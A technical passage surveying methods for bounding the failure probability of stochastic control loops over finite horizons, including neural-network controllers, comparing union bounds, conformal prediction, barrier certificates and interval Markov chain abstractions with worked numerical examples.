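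Dividing the risk unequally among steps can also reduce the clearance needed near obstacles. The union bound only requires the per-step risks to add up to the total, so *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allocates risk while the controller runs. Suppose a robot has a risk budget of 0.01 for 1,000 steps and passes close to an obstacle at only one of them. With equal shares, it needs a clearance of 4.42 standard deviations at every step. If the dangerous step gets half the budget, the clearance needed there falls to 2.81, while the clearance at the other 999 steps rises slightly to 4.56.

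These bounds depend on thin tails. With only the variance of the state, Chebyshev's inequality gives a half-width proportional to √(T/δ), which for the scalar loop is 7.3 at ten steps and 231 at 10,000. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) shows the practical effect on a chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers. With an earlier tube based on Markov's inequality, which uses only an average, the controller found no feasible plan for any allowed failure probability below 0.04. With the new tube, it found one at 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated trajectories stayed safe.

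The loop must also contract, meaning that L is below 1. If L is exactly 1, Ψ grows in proportion to T, and if L is larger, Ψ grows exponentially. This is a problem for neural controllers because a verifier may be unable to prove the true value of L. In the scalar loop, the uncontrolled system has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9 and the controller has one of 0.4. The controller pushes against the motion, so the true L is 0.5. But Lipschitz constants have no sign, so a verifier that analyses the two parts separately must add them and gets 1.3. This raises the half-width for ten steps from 0.90 to 12.9. To get 0.5, the verifier must analyse the closed loop as a whole.

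For continuous time, where the union bound alone is not enough, Liu and colleagues use a martingale argument, which bounds the largest deviation over a whole stretch of time at once. For contracting systems, applying it to the entire horizon gives a tube that is far too wide at early times. Their better tube cuts the horizon into short intervals, uses the martingale argument within each and adds up their failure probabilities. For discrete-time loops, they find that single-step intervals, which amount to the plain union bound, are best when L is 0.99. At L = 0.9999 the best interval is 19 steps, but in many applications a single step is close to the best choice.

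*Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) computes sets that contain a simulated vehicle with probability 99.9% and concludes that the vehicle avoids every obstacle throughout the time interval from 0 to 5 with at least that probability. Liu and colleagues point out that reachable sets of this kind can certify safety only at a single instant. The 99.9% therefore bounds only the marginal violation probability, meaning the probability of a violation at any given instant. Liu and colleagues' own tube covers the whole interval, and they use it to verify a similar vehicle at the same level.

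### Neural loops

The studies above mostly use hand-designed controllers. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead verifies a simulated robot steered by a ReLU network with three hidden layers and 32 neurons in total. The robot moves in a plane with obstacles and Gaussian noise, and the network takes laser distance measurements as input. The paper reports bounds for horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps.

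Their method divides the workspace into cells. For each pair of cells, a solver searches for a state in one cell from which the robot reaches the other with probability at least q, adjusting q until no such state exists. The verifier then combines these upper bounds backwards in time. Each bound uses the worst state for its pair, so the bounds for leaving a cell can add up to more than 1. If they added up to 1.1 everywhere, nine steps would inflate the result by a factor of about 2.4. Sun and colleagues limit this by capping the total at 1, counting the most dangerous cells first, and by merging cells when no single state is likely to reach both. The gap between their bound and the estimate from about 10,000 simulated trajectories still widens with the horizon.

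This is a recursion over cells, not a union bound. However, Sun and colleagues define their probability as the probability of being in an unsafe position after k steps, which is a marginal violation probability. Bounding the failure probability over nine steps from these numbers therefore still requires adding the bounds for all nine.

When the system is unknown, conformal prediction can supply the per-step bounds from data. At each step, the verifier measures a model's prediction errors on a set of calibration trajectories and takes a high quantile of them as a radius. For a new trajectory from the same distribution, the error at that step exceeds the radius with probability at most α. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes calibrating each step separately and then applying a union bound as a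 common workaround for the dependence between errors within a trajectory.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply this to neural controllers that they train together with a neural model of the system. They split a total miss probability of 0.1 over the horizon and check that the predicted states, enlarged by the radii, stay safe. For a cart that balances a pole, their controller's certified safety probability stays high through at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods gives a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

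Their figures also show that, with 1,000 calibration trajectories, splitting a total failure probability of 0.1 equally across steps works for at most 100 steps. At 50 steps, each radius is already the second-largest error in the calibration set, and beyond 100 steps even the largest error is too small to give a valid radius. Under a Gaussian model, the radius grows with the square root of log T, but here the number of trajectories must grow in proportion to T to keep the radii finite.

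The other limit comes from how they combine the parts of the proof. They take the fraction of 2,000 test trajectories that pass the check, minus a sampling margin of 0.03, and multiply it by 0.9 for the conformal step and 0.95 for statistical confidence. Even if every trajectory passes, the certified safety probability is at most 0.83, so the bound on the failure probability can't go below 17% at any horizon. The theorem behind this calculation also assumes that the 0.9 holds for every initial state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over initial states. An argument that needs only the average gives almost the same number when nearly all trajectories pass, but the difference can matter when many fail.

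Calibrating whole trajectories avoids splitting the failure probability across steps. The verifier scores each trajectory by its largest weighted error over all steps and computes one quantile of these scores. Ma and colleagues also tried this and found that the resulting bound was nearly the same as the union bound in most cases, and that the union bound was better in one drone experiment. They attribute this to the errors being similar in size at different steps, which leaves little for the weights to improve. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) also scores each trajectory once, by how well it meets the whole specification, and estimates risk from those scores without summing over steps.

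Statistical methods must also split the probability that the calibration itself went wrong. According to *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a robot motion planner that relied on the union bound would have to divide both this probability and the allowed collision probability by the number of steps times the number of obstacles. Dividing the probability of bad calibration by 100 adds only a logarithmic term to the amount of data needed, but dividing the allowed collision probability by 100 requires evidence about events a hundred times rarer.

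Some guarantees therefore split only the less demanding of the two probabilities, the probability of bad calibration. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) divides it over K time steps so that, with the stated confidence, all its reachable sets are valid at once. But a valid set may still miss the state at its own step with probability up to α. The probability of a miss somewhere along the trajectory may be as high as Kα. If α is 0.05, this union bound reaches 1 at 20 steps and becomes vacuous.

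## Barrier certificates over a finite horizon

The tightest union bound for the scalar loop requires the distribution of the state at every step. A barrier certificate avoids this. Such a function B is non-negative, is at least 1 on unsafe states, and has an expected value of at most B(x) + β one step after any safe state x. The verifier proves this once, without following the loop through time. If η is the largest value of B among the permitted starting states, the failure probability over T steps is at most

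η + βT.

*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2021) traces this bound to a theorem in Harold Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967).

### Deriving the bound

Laurenti and Lahijanian derive the bound from the exact backward recursion for V_k(x), the probability of being unsafe at some step from k to T, given state x at step k. The claim is that V_k(x) is at most B(x) + (T − k)β.

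- At the horizon, V_T is 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones. B is at least 1 on unsafe states and never negative, so the claim holds.
- Now suppose it holds at step k + 1. On an unsafe state, V_k is 1, and B alone is already at least that.
- On a safe state, V_k(x) is the expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state. By assumption this is at most the expected value of B there, plus (T − k − 1)β. The expected value of B is at most B(x) + β, which brings the total to B(x) + (T − k)β.

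After T rounds, the claim at the starting state is the bound η + βT.

The constant β can't be negative, so its best value is 0 even if B falls on average from every safe state. With β = 0, the bound holds for all time. But β can't be 0 when η is below 1 and the system has additive Gaussian noise on a bounded safe set, because every trajectory eventually fails.

The horizon enters only in the final multiplication, so the same certificate covers ten steps or ten thousand and takes no longer to check. It also covers every starting state at which B is at most η. Finding a good B is the hard part. Jagtap and colleagues point out that a certificate may not exist for a given system, and that no algorithm is guaranteed to find one even when it does.

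### How the worst state sets the slope

For the scalar loop, a natural first choice is B = x². It is at least 1 outside the safe set and 0 at the start, so η is 0. The expected value of x² at the next state is 0.25x² + 0.04, which means that the expected change is

0.04 − 0.75x².

The change is largest at the centre, where it equals 0.04. The bound is therefore 0.04T and becomes vacuous at step 25, when the true failure probability is about 0.035%.

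This happens because the bound adds β at every step, wherever the state is, and β is the largest expected rise in x² over the whole safe set, which occurs at the centre. Once the state is more than 0.23 from the centre, x² falls on average, but the bound does not account for this. In the real loop, the rises and falls soon cancel and the expected value of x² settles at 0.053, while the bound keeps growing.

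A much better certificate is B = exp(8(x² − 1)), which equals 1 at the edge of the safe set and 0.00034 at the centre. Because the noise is Gaussian, the expected value of B at the next state has a closed form, about 1.67 exp(5.56x² − 8). The largest expected rise in one step is 0.00024, at |x| = 0.24, so the bound becomes vacuous after about 4,200 steps.

The exponent 8 is close to the best choice. With 8.25 the bound lasts about 4,400 steps, but with 9.375 the expected value of B doubles at every step from every state, so β is 1 and the bound is vacuous after one step. Jung's small-noise formula for the mean exit time of this loop also has the exponent 9.375.

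The simplest certificate is 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones. Its β is 0.0062, and it gives the same bound as the worst-step union bound. Laurenti and Lahijanian warn against using this certificate when only a few regions have a serious chance of leaving the safe set, because those regions determine β for the entire set.

We can measure how much of the exponential certificate's looseness comes from using the worst state. Capping B at 1 outside the safe set is allowed and lowers β slightly, to 0.00023. A trajectory that fails then ends with B exactly equal to 1, so in the long run the average expected rise per step equals the true failure rate, 1.48 × 10⁻⁵. The bound's slope is about fifteen times higher because the bound applies the rise at the worst state to every step.

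An ideal certificate would have the same expected rise everywhere. Let m(x) be the mean number of steps until the loop first leaves the safe set from x, with m = 0 on unsafe states. One step from a safe state lowers the expected remaining time by exactly 1. The function

B(x) = 1 − m(x)/m(0)

therefore rises by exactly 1/m(0) on average from every safe state. It is 0 at the centre, where the mean exit time is longest, and 1 on unsafe states. Its bound is T/m(0), which lasts for about 67,600 steps.

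No other certificate gives a non-vacuous bound over a longer horizon from the centre. For any certificate, B must rise from its starting value to at least 1 before a trajectory fails, and it rises by at most β per step on average, so the mean exit time is at least (1 − η)/β. This is also the horizon at which the certificate's bound becomes vacuous.

| Certificate for the scalar loop | η | β | State with the largest rise | Longest horizon with a bound of 1% or less | Vacuous near |
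|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | None | 25 steps |
| 0 if safe, 1 if unsafe | 0 | 0.0062 | ±1 | 1 step | 161 steps |
| exp(8(x² − 1)) | 0.00034 | 0.00024 | ±0.24 | 40 steps | 4,200 steps |
| 1 − m(x)/m(0) | 0 | 0.0000148 | All equal | About 680 steps | 67,600 steps |

The last row is generally impractical because computing m is about as hard as computing the failure probability. But it shows that a linear bound can be nearly exact at short horizons if B has the right shape. Richer families of functions can approximate that shape better, although the improvement may stop early. On Laurenti and Lahijanian's random walk, raising the degree of a polynomial certificate from 12 to 16 left the certified safety probability at 0.8386.

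A verifier could also use a different function at each step. If the function for step k is V_k itself, its expected value doesn't rise, and the bound equals the true failure probability. However, this requires T functions instead of one, and the V_k are too hard to compute.

### Certificates that contract

Many certificates do more than rise slowly. They also shrink in proportion to their size, so that from every safe state the expected next value is at most

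(1 − a)B(x) + b,

where a lies between 0 and 1. For B = x² in the scalar loop, a is 0.75 and b is 0.04. Kushner gave two finite-time bounds for this case, which Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, apply to stable systems with unbounded noise. The choice between them depends on whether a or b is larger.

If a is at least b, the failure probability is at most

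1 − (1 − η)(1 − b)^T.

This bound never reaches 1 when η and b are below 1. The proof is another backward induction, this time on the survival probability. Suppose that with k steps left, the probability of surviving from any state is at least (1 − B)(1 − b)^k. This holds trivially on unsafe states, where the expression is zero or negative. With k + 1 steps left, the probability of surviving from a safe state x is at least (1 − b)^k times the expected value of 1 − B at the next state. That expected value is at least 1 − b − (1 − a)B(x), which is at least (1 − b)(1 − B(x)) because a ≥ b. The survival probability is therefore at least (1 − B(x))(1 − b)^(k+1).

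If a is smaller than b, the failure probability is at most

η(1 − a)^T + (b/a)(1 − (1 − a)^T).

Suppose the expected next value is at most 0.99B + 0.02 and B starts at 0. Ignoring the contraction gives the linear bound 0.02T, which becomes vacuous at 50 steps, while Kushner's second bound becomes vacuous at 69. Kushner's two bounds agree when the contraction rate a (here 0.01) equals the additive constant b (here 0.02).

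For B = x² in the scalar loop, the first bound is 1 − 0.96^T. This bound is not vacuous at step 25, but it has already reached 64%, and it passes 99% at step 113. Contraction doesn't make up for a poorly shaped certificate, because the bound still rises by 0.04 in the first step.

The exponential certificate also meets the first condition, with a and b both about 0.00024. The table compares the resulting bound with the linear one.

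| Horizon T | Linear bound, η + βT | Bound using contraction | True failure probability (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.012% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 21% | 1.5% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 61% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | Vacuous | 91% | 14% |

The improvement is negligible when the bound is small, as with the product form of the union bound, so meeting a target of 1% or less requires a lower β.

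Culbertson and colleagues instead multiply the certificate by a factor that grows at each step, to undo the contraction, and add an allowance for the noise still to come. The result is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever passes a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. In 1,500 simulated runs of a simple vehicle model with Gaussian noise, many more trajectories stayed within the limit than the bound guaranteed, and Culbertson and colleagues call the bound quite weak.

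They also apply Kushner's bounds to a simulated two-legged robot that walks ten steps over ground of random height. The guaranteed probability drops quickly as the ground gets rougher, although the simulated robot keeps walking. They estimate b by random sampling, so the resulting number is an estimate and not a proven bound.

### Bounds that level off below 1

Overlooking the condition that separates Kushner's two formulas can produce a false guarantee. The second formula tends to b/a as T grows. When b is larger than a, this limit is above 1, so the bound eventually becomes vacuous, as it should if every trajectory eventually fails. When b is smaller than a, the formula levels off below 1 and is not a valid bound on the failure probability, although it can be mistaken for a guarantee for all time.

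A system with two states is enough to show the error. From the safe state, the next state is unsafe with probability 0.1. Let B be 0 on the safe state and 1 on the unsafe one. From the safe state, the expected next value is 0.1, so the contraction condition holds with b = 0.1 and any a, including a = 0.5. Some papers write the condition as B/α + β; in that notation α is 2 and β is 0.1. The second formula gives

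0.2 × (1 − 0.5^T),

which is 0.15 for two steps. But the probability of failing within two steps is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. As T grows, the formula levels off at 0.2, while the true probability tends to 1.

The proof breaks down on the unsafe state. The backward induction requires the formula to give at least 1 wherever the system has already failed. With B = 1, the formula gives (1 − a)^T + (b/a)(1 − (1 − a)^T), which is at least 1 only if b is at least a. In the α notation, the missing condition is β ≥ 1 − 1/α. The example would need β to be at least 0.5, but β is only 0.1, so Kushner's first formula applies and gives exactly 0.19.

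In such cases, the second formula can bound the marginal violation probability, which is the probability of being unsafe at step T. If the contraction condition also holds on unsafe states, the formula bounds the expected value of B at step T, which is at least that probability.

The mistake can look convincing in the scalar loop with B = x². The ratio b/a is 0.04/0.75, or 5.3%, and the contraction holds at every state, safe or unsafe. The marginal violation probability stays below 5.3% at every step, but the failure probability exceeds 5.3% after about 3,700 steps.

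A reader can check a reported formula by letting T go to infinity. For a loop with additive Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, a limit below 1 means that the formula is wrong or bounds something else. The two-state example provides a second test because its true failure probability, 1 − 0.9^T, is known at every horizon. A formula that fails either test isn't a valid bound on the failure probability, though one that passes both may still be wrong.

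Mazouz and colleagues include a contraction factor α of at least 1 in their certificate condition but use only the linear bound η + βT. This bound is still valid because a certificate that satisfies the condition with contraction also satisfies the weaker condition without it.

### Certificates for neural closed loops

In the scalar loop, a short formula gives the expected value of a certificate at the next state. For a neural loop, the verifier must bound this value over every safe state without an exact description of how the network behaves across those states. Any looseness in that bound increases β, which is then multiplied by the horizon.

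Mazouz and colleagues handle this by dividing the safe set into regions and bounding the network in each region between two linear functions. They then search for a polynomial certificate that works for every function between those bounds. The polynomial is a sum of squares, which guarantees that it is never negative and makes the search a convex optimisation problem. Its degree must be at least 2, because the only linear functions that are non-negative everywhere are constants.

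The experiments cover ten networks, each representing the closed loop of a simulated machine. The results below use degree-4 polynomials and the finest division into regions reported for each network.

| Machine | State dimension | Hidden layers × neurons | Regions | β | Certified safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 × 64 | 480 | 0.211 | 0.788 |
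| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.458 | 0.492 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| Husky wheeled robot | 4 | 1 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.347 | 0.539 |
| Husky wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.863 | 0.088 |

The description of these experiments doesn't state the horizon. For the two-link pendulum, β is 0.863 and the certified probability is 0.088, which corresponds to a failure bound of 0.912. If β were the rise per step, two steps would push the failure bound above 1.7. So either the horizon is a single step, or the values in the β column already include the multiplication by the horizon. If the horizon is a single step, the bound for the pole on a cart becomes vacuous at the third step. If the values include the multiplication, readers can't calculate the bound for another horizon without knowing the original one.

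The values of β also depend as much on the analysis of the network as on the machine. For the pendulum with one hidden layer and 120 regions, replacing the two linear functions with constant upper and lower limits raises β from 0.005 to 0.531, even though the loop is the same. Finer regions lower β but take longer to compute. For the pole on a cart, going from 960 to 3,840 regions lowers β from 0.625 to 0.385 and raises the computing time from about 18 minutes to 225.

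This looseness shortens the useful horizon in the scalar loop. Suppose the verifier can locate the mean of the next state only to within 0.05, so it must allow for any mean between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05. For the certificate exp(8(x² − 1)), β rises from 0.00024 to 0.0029, and the bound becomes vacuous after about 345 steps instead of 4,200. Changing the 8 to 7 to suit the less certain loop extends this to about 1,070 steps, still only a quarter of the original horizon. The error is small compared with the width of the safe set, but it has a large effect because the certificate is steep and the error applies at every step.

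When the certified probability falls short of 0.95, Mazouz and colleagues add a second controller that acts only in regions where the barrier's expected rise per step exceeds (0.05 − η)/T. This limit shrinks as the horizon T grows, so extending a guarantee from ten steps to a thousand may require the controller to act almost everywhere, even if it rarely needs to act over ten steps.

With this controller and the linear enclosures, they report β = 10⁻⁶ for every loop that needed it, and a certified probability of at least 0.95 in all but two cases. If β is the rise per step and η is 0.049, the failure bound stays below 10% for 51,000 steps. But β is the same for loops with two to six state dimensions, so it looks more like a limit set in the optimisation than a property of the loops.

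### Neural networks as certificates

Mathiesen and colleagues use a neural network for the certificate instead. The network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and training minimises η + βT for a chosen horizon T while penalising violations of the other conditions. A separate verifier then bounds the trained certificate between linear functions in each region and splits the regions where the bounds are too loose. None of the three test systems contains a neural controller, so the results do not show how well neural certificates work for a neural closed loop.

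All three tests use a horizon of ten steps. The table compares the neural certificates with the best polynomial certificates found, which have degrees up to 15.

| System | State dimension | Best polynomial certificate | Neural certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear population model | 2 | 0.999761 | 0.999969 |
| Polynomial system | 2 | 0.681383 | 0.991664 |
| Car steering in a circle | 3 | None found | 0.870272 |

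On the polynomial system, the neural certificate reduces the failure bound from about 32% to 0.8%. Mathiesen and colleagues attribute this to its more flexible shape, which can follow the outline of the unsafe regions without rising near the starting states. The gain is small for the linear model, and training and verification take a few hours, compared with minutes for the polynomial.

The 87% safety bound for the car allows a 13% chance of failure, but under the model's parameters the car can't leave the square within the ten-step horizon. It starts 0.95 from the nearest edge and moves exactly 0.1 per step, since noise affects only its heading. Its first step runs parallel to that edge, and the remaining nine can bring it at most 0.9 closer.

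These certificates can also miss some failures. Mathiesen and colleagues model each system only within a bounded region, and their definition of safety counts leaving that region as a failure. But to simplify the calculation, they set the certificate to 0 outside the region, when it should be at least 1 wherever the system has failed. A disturbance that carries the state from the safe set straight out of the region therefore adds nothing to β. This could matter for the car, because its region also limits the heading to 90 degrees either way, and after ten steps the average heading has already turned by about 60 degrees. Setting the certificate to 1 outside the region would account for these exits.

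A certified probability at a single horizon is also a poor guide to longer ones. The car's failure bound is 0.13 at ten steps, but this could come from η, from β or from both. If η is 0, the bound becomes vacuous after 77 steps. If β is close to 0, the bound hardly changes for thousands of steps. Mathiesen and colleagues find that training for a flatter certificate lowers β but raises η, so the best balance depends on the horizon. A certificate trained for ten steps remains valid at a thousand, but one trained for a thousand would usually give a better bound there. If a report lists η and β separately, readers can calculate the bound at any horizon by multiplying β by the number of steps and adding η.

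## Finite abstractions and the build-up of their error

A barrier certificate applies the rise at its worst state to every step. A finite abstraction avoids much of this loss by tracking roughly where the state is. It divides the safe set into cells, adds one state for "unsafe", and runs the backward recursion on the resulting Markov chain. Because the chain has finitely many states, each step of the recursion is ordinary arithmetic. The difficulty is that each cell contains infinitely many states with slightly different transition probabilities.

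*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that an abstraction can use either a single number for each transition probability or a lower and an upper bound. An abstraction with single numbers needs a separate error term, which grows in proportion to the horizon. An abstraction with bounds, called an interval Markov chain, includes the error in the chain itself.

### One point per cell

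The first kind picks one point in each cell, usually the centre c, and treats every state x in the cell as if it were c. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions from x and from c measures the error. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states in all cells.

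Let V_k be the true failure probability from step k onwards, W_k the chain's version of it, and e_k the largest difference between the two. Write E_x for the expected value one step after x. For any safe state x in a cell with centre c,

V_k(x) − W_k(x) = (E_x[V_{k+1}] − E_c[V_{k+1}]) + E_c[V_{k+1} − W_{k+1}].

The first part is at most ε in size, because V_{k+1} lies between 0 and 1. The second is at most e_{k+1}, the error from later steps. So e_k is at most ε + e_{k+1}. At the horizon the two functions agree, and going back T steps gives a total error of at most

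εT.

In the scalar loop, a state in a cell of width 0.01 is at most 0.005 from the centre, so the means of the two next-state distributions differ by at most 0.0025. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a small distance d apart, the total variation distance is about d/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.005 here. The proven bound on failure within T steps is therefore the failure probability computed on the chain plus 0.005T. The bound is 5% at ten steps, when the true failure probability is 0.012%, and becomes vacuous near step 200. Cutting the per-step error ε to 0.00001, which is still two thirds of the loop's true failure rate, takes about 100,000 cells.

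General formulas can be looser still. Lavaei and colleagues give an error equal to the product of T, the cell width, the volume of the state space and the Lipschitz constant of the transition density, which limits how fast the density changes as the current state moves. For the scalar loop with cells of width 0.01, this is 0.06 per step, because the formula uses the steepest change at every possible next state. They note that adaptive grids, which vary the cell size, can tighten the result.

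They also point out that the error grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Halving the noise makes the scalar loop far safer, but it doubles ε, so the bound becomes vacuous after 100 steps instead of 200. ε grows because the two distributions get narrower while their means stay the same distance apart, so they overlap less.

The failure probability computed from the chain is far more accurate than this guarantee implies. Moving the state to the centre of its cell has about the same effect as adding a very small disturbance, and with 200 cells it changes the scalar loop's failure rate by less than 0.1%. The proof can't use this because it assumes only that V_{k+1} lies between 0 and 1.

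Keeping the error small can require many cells. *StocHy* (2019), which introduces a newer tool, reports a test of FAUST², a software tool that builds abstractions of this kind. The error of FAUST² was 1 on every grid up to 3,481 states and fell to 0.9 with 4,225 states, which is still too large for most purposes.

### Choosing the worst probabilities

An interval Markov chain records the lowest and highest probability of each transition over all states in the starting cell. At every step, the recursion uses the probabilities within these intervals that add up to 1 and make failure most likely. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe this as a relaxation of the harder problem of finding the single worst state in each cell. With intervals, the transition probabilities used for a cell may come from different states.

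To find the best choice, the program first gives every destination its lowest probability. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous destination and moving to the next most dangerous whenever one reaches its highest probability. The order of danger is the same for every starting cell, so the program sorts the destinations only once per step.

As a numerical example of one step, we divide the scalar loop's safe set into five cells of width 0.4. The loop is symmetric, so we can merge mirror-image cells and track only the distance from the centre. The inner cell covers distances up to 0.2, the middle cell 0.2 to 0.6, and the outer cell 0.6 to 1. If the state is in the middle cell with two steps left, the mean of the next state is between 0.1 and 0.3 from the centre.

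| Destination | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Failure bound from there, one step left | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.000003 | 0.00023 | 1 | 0.00023 |
| Outer cell | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.0062 | 0.067 |
| Middle cell | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.00023 | 0.631 |
| Inner cell | 0.302 | 0.625 | 0.000003 | 0.302 |

The lowest probabilities add up to about 0.678, which leaves 0.322 to assign. The unsafe state gets 0.0002, the outer cell 0.060 and the middle cell 0.262, leaving none for the inner cell. Multiplying each chosen probability by the failure bound from that destination and summing gives 0.00079. The true two-step failure probability ranges from 0.000015 at the inner edge of the middle cell to 0.00030 at its outer edge.

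In this case the worst choice matches the real distribution from the outer edge, x = 0.6. The upper bound is too high because the recursion treats the state as if it were at the outer edge of each new cell, wherever it actually lands. The bound is therefore the failure probability of a loop whose state is moved to the outer edge of its cell before every step.

### How the gap compounds

The scalar loop halves each of these pushes at the next step, so together they never move the state by more than one cell width. With 200 cells of width 0.01, the average shift is about 0.005, which raises the slope of the bound by roughly 10%. With five cells, the slope is 0.00045, about 31 times the true rate. The table compares the two interval chains with the one-point method.

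| Horizon T | One point per cell, 200 cells | Interval chain, 5 cells | Interval chain, 200 cells (estimate) | True failure probability (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.35% | 0.013% | 0.012% |
| 100 | 50% | 4.3% | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | Vacuous | 36% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Five cells with intervals do better than 200 cells with one point each. With 200 cells, the interval chain keeps the failure bound below 1% for about 620 steps, compared with 40 for the exponential barrier certificate.

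Choosing the least harmful probabilities at each step instead of the worst gives a lower bound on the failure probability. The gap between the two bounds builds up because each step back from the horizon carries over the gap from the later steps and adds to it. The amount added depends on how much the failure probability differs between the destination cells. Shifting some probability from one cell to a neighbour with almost the same risk adds almost nothing to the gap. The one-point error term instead treats every shift as if it moved the state from certain safety to certain failure.

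The interval recursion also can't produce a bound above 1, because it only averages numbers between 0 and 1. For the scalar loop with 200 cells, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is about 0.3 percentage points at 1,000 steps. It peaks at roughly 7 points near step 67,000 and then shrinks as both bounds approach 1. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) found the same long-run pattern on a two-dimensional process, where the gap went to zero as the horizon grew while the error of FAUST² kept increasing. Even at a horizon of two steps, the interval method's error was about ten times smaller than that of FAUST² on the same grid.

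The interval bound isn't guaranteed to be better, though. Intervals can allow combinations of probabilities that no state produces, and the recursion will use them if they make failure more likely. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six regions in a row, s₁ to s₆, and noise divided into five equally likely ranges. Starting from s₁, the first range leads to s₁ or s₂, the second to s₂ or s₃, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to s₅ or s₆.

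Suppose that s₅ and s₆ are unsafe. Two noise ranges can lead to s₅ and one can lead to s₆, so the highest probabilities of reaching them are 2/5 and 1/5. An interval chain allows both values at once, which gives a failure probability of 3/5. But only the last two noise ranges can lead to either region, so the true probability is at most 2/5. The chain also allows a failure probability of 0, although the fifth range always leads to s₅ or s₆ and the true probability is therefore at least 1/5.

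Gracia and Lahijanian remedy this by keeping the noise ranges in the model. Each range has a fixed probability of 1/5, and the recursion selects only which of that range's possible regions the state enters. In the example, this gives exactly 1/5 and 2/5. They prove that, for the same division of the states and the noise, the resulting set of distributions is never larger than the one from intervals, even if the intervals also cover groups of regions. The method needs more memory because it stores the possible regions for each noise range.

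### Bounds on the network's output

To compute the transition intervals for a neural loop, the verifier first bounds the network's output over a whole cell. It uses those bounds to bound the mean of the next state, then finds the lowest and highest transition probabilities over that range of means. Looser output bounds give a wider range of means and so wider intervals.

In the middle cell of the scalar loop, x lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The uncontrolled part of the next state, 0.9x, therefore lies between 0.18 and 0.54, and the network's action lies between −0.24 and −0.08. If the verifier adds these ranges without using the fact that both depend on the same x, it gets a mean between −0.06 and 0.46, while the true range is 0.1 to 0.3. The wider range raises the computed maximum probability of leaving the safe set in one step from 0.00023 to 0.0035, a factor of about fifteen.

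Smaller cells largely fix this problem, because the extra range shrinks with the cell. At a width of 0.01, analysing the two parts separately raises the slope of the bound by a little under 30%, compared with 10% when the verifier analyses the loop as a whole. An output error that doesn't shrink with the cell is more serious. If the verifier can only locate the mean to within 0.05, the recursion can shift the state outwards by that much at every step. These shifts add up to about 0.1, and the slope settles at roughly six times the true rate even with very fine cells. For the exponential barrier certificate, an error of the same size raised the slope about twelvefold.

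*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) widens intervals in a similar way for systems without a neural controller. Standard abstractions assign one input to each action, but in this method an action allows any input within a small ball around a chosen value. The method therefore takes the lowest and highest transition probabilities over every state in the cell and every input in the ball. A verifier for a neural loop could use the same calculation, replacing the ball with the network's proven output range.

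### The random-walk comparison

Laurenti and Lahijanian's ten-step random walk starts within 0.25 of the centre and is safe while it stays between −1 and 1. Their full results show how much the cell width matters.

| Method | Proven lower bound on safety |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 | 0.8386 |
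| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural barrier, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 |
| Barrier equal to 0 if safe, 1 if unsafe | 0 |
| Interval chain, cells of width 0.1 | 0.751 |
| Interval chain, cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True safety probability | 0.9884 |

The coarse chain with 20 cells does worse than a degree-4 polynomial. (The paper also gives its result as 0.756 in a figure caption.) With 100 cells, the failure bound is a tenth as large, about twice the true value.

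Cell width matters more here than in the scalar loop because nothing pulls the random walk back towards the centre. The pushes to the outer edge average half a cell per step, and they add up without being reduced. Over ten steps they total about 0.5 for cells of width 0.1 and about 0.1 for cells of width 0.02, while the worst starting state is 0.75 from the boundary. A rough calculation that replaces the pushes with a steady outward drift gives failure bounds of 0.23 and 0.023, close to the reported ones.

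On the same grids, the one-point method would give a much looser bound. Its error term is about 0.2 per step on the coarse grid, so the bound becomes vacuous well before the tenth step. On the fine grid, the error term is about 0.04 per step, or 0.4 over the whole horizon.

### Convergence and cost

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the interval chain's failure bound converges to the true failure probability as the cells shrink, for every starting state and any fixed horizon. The theorem assumes a bounded, box-shaped safe set, a uniform grid, and transition probabilities that vary with the state at a limited rate. Barrier certificates have no such guarantee in general, because β is a single limit for the whole safe set.

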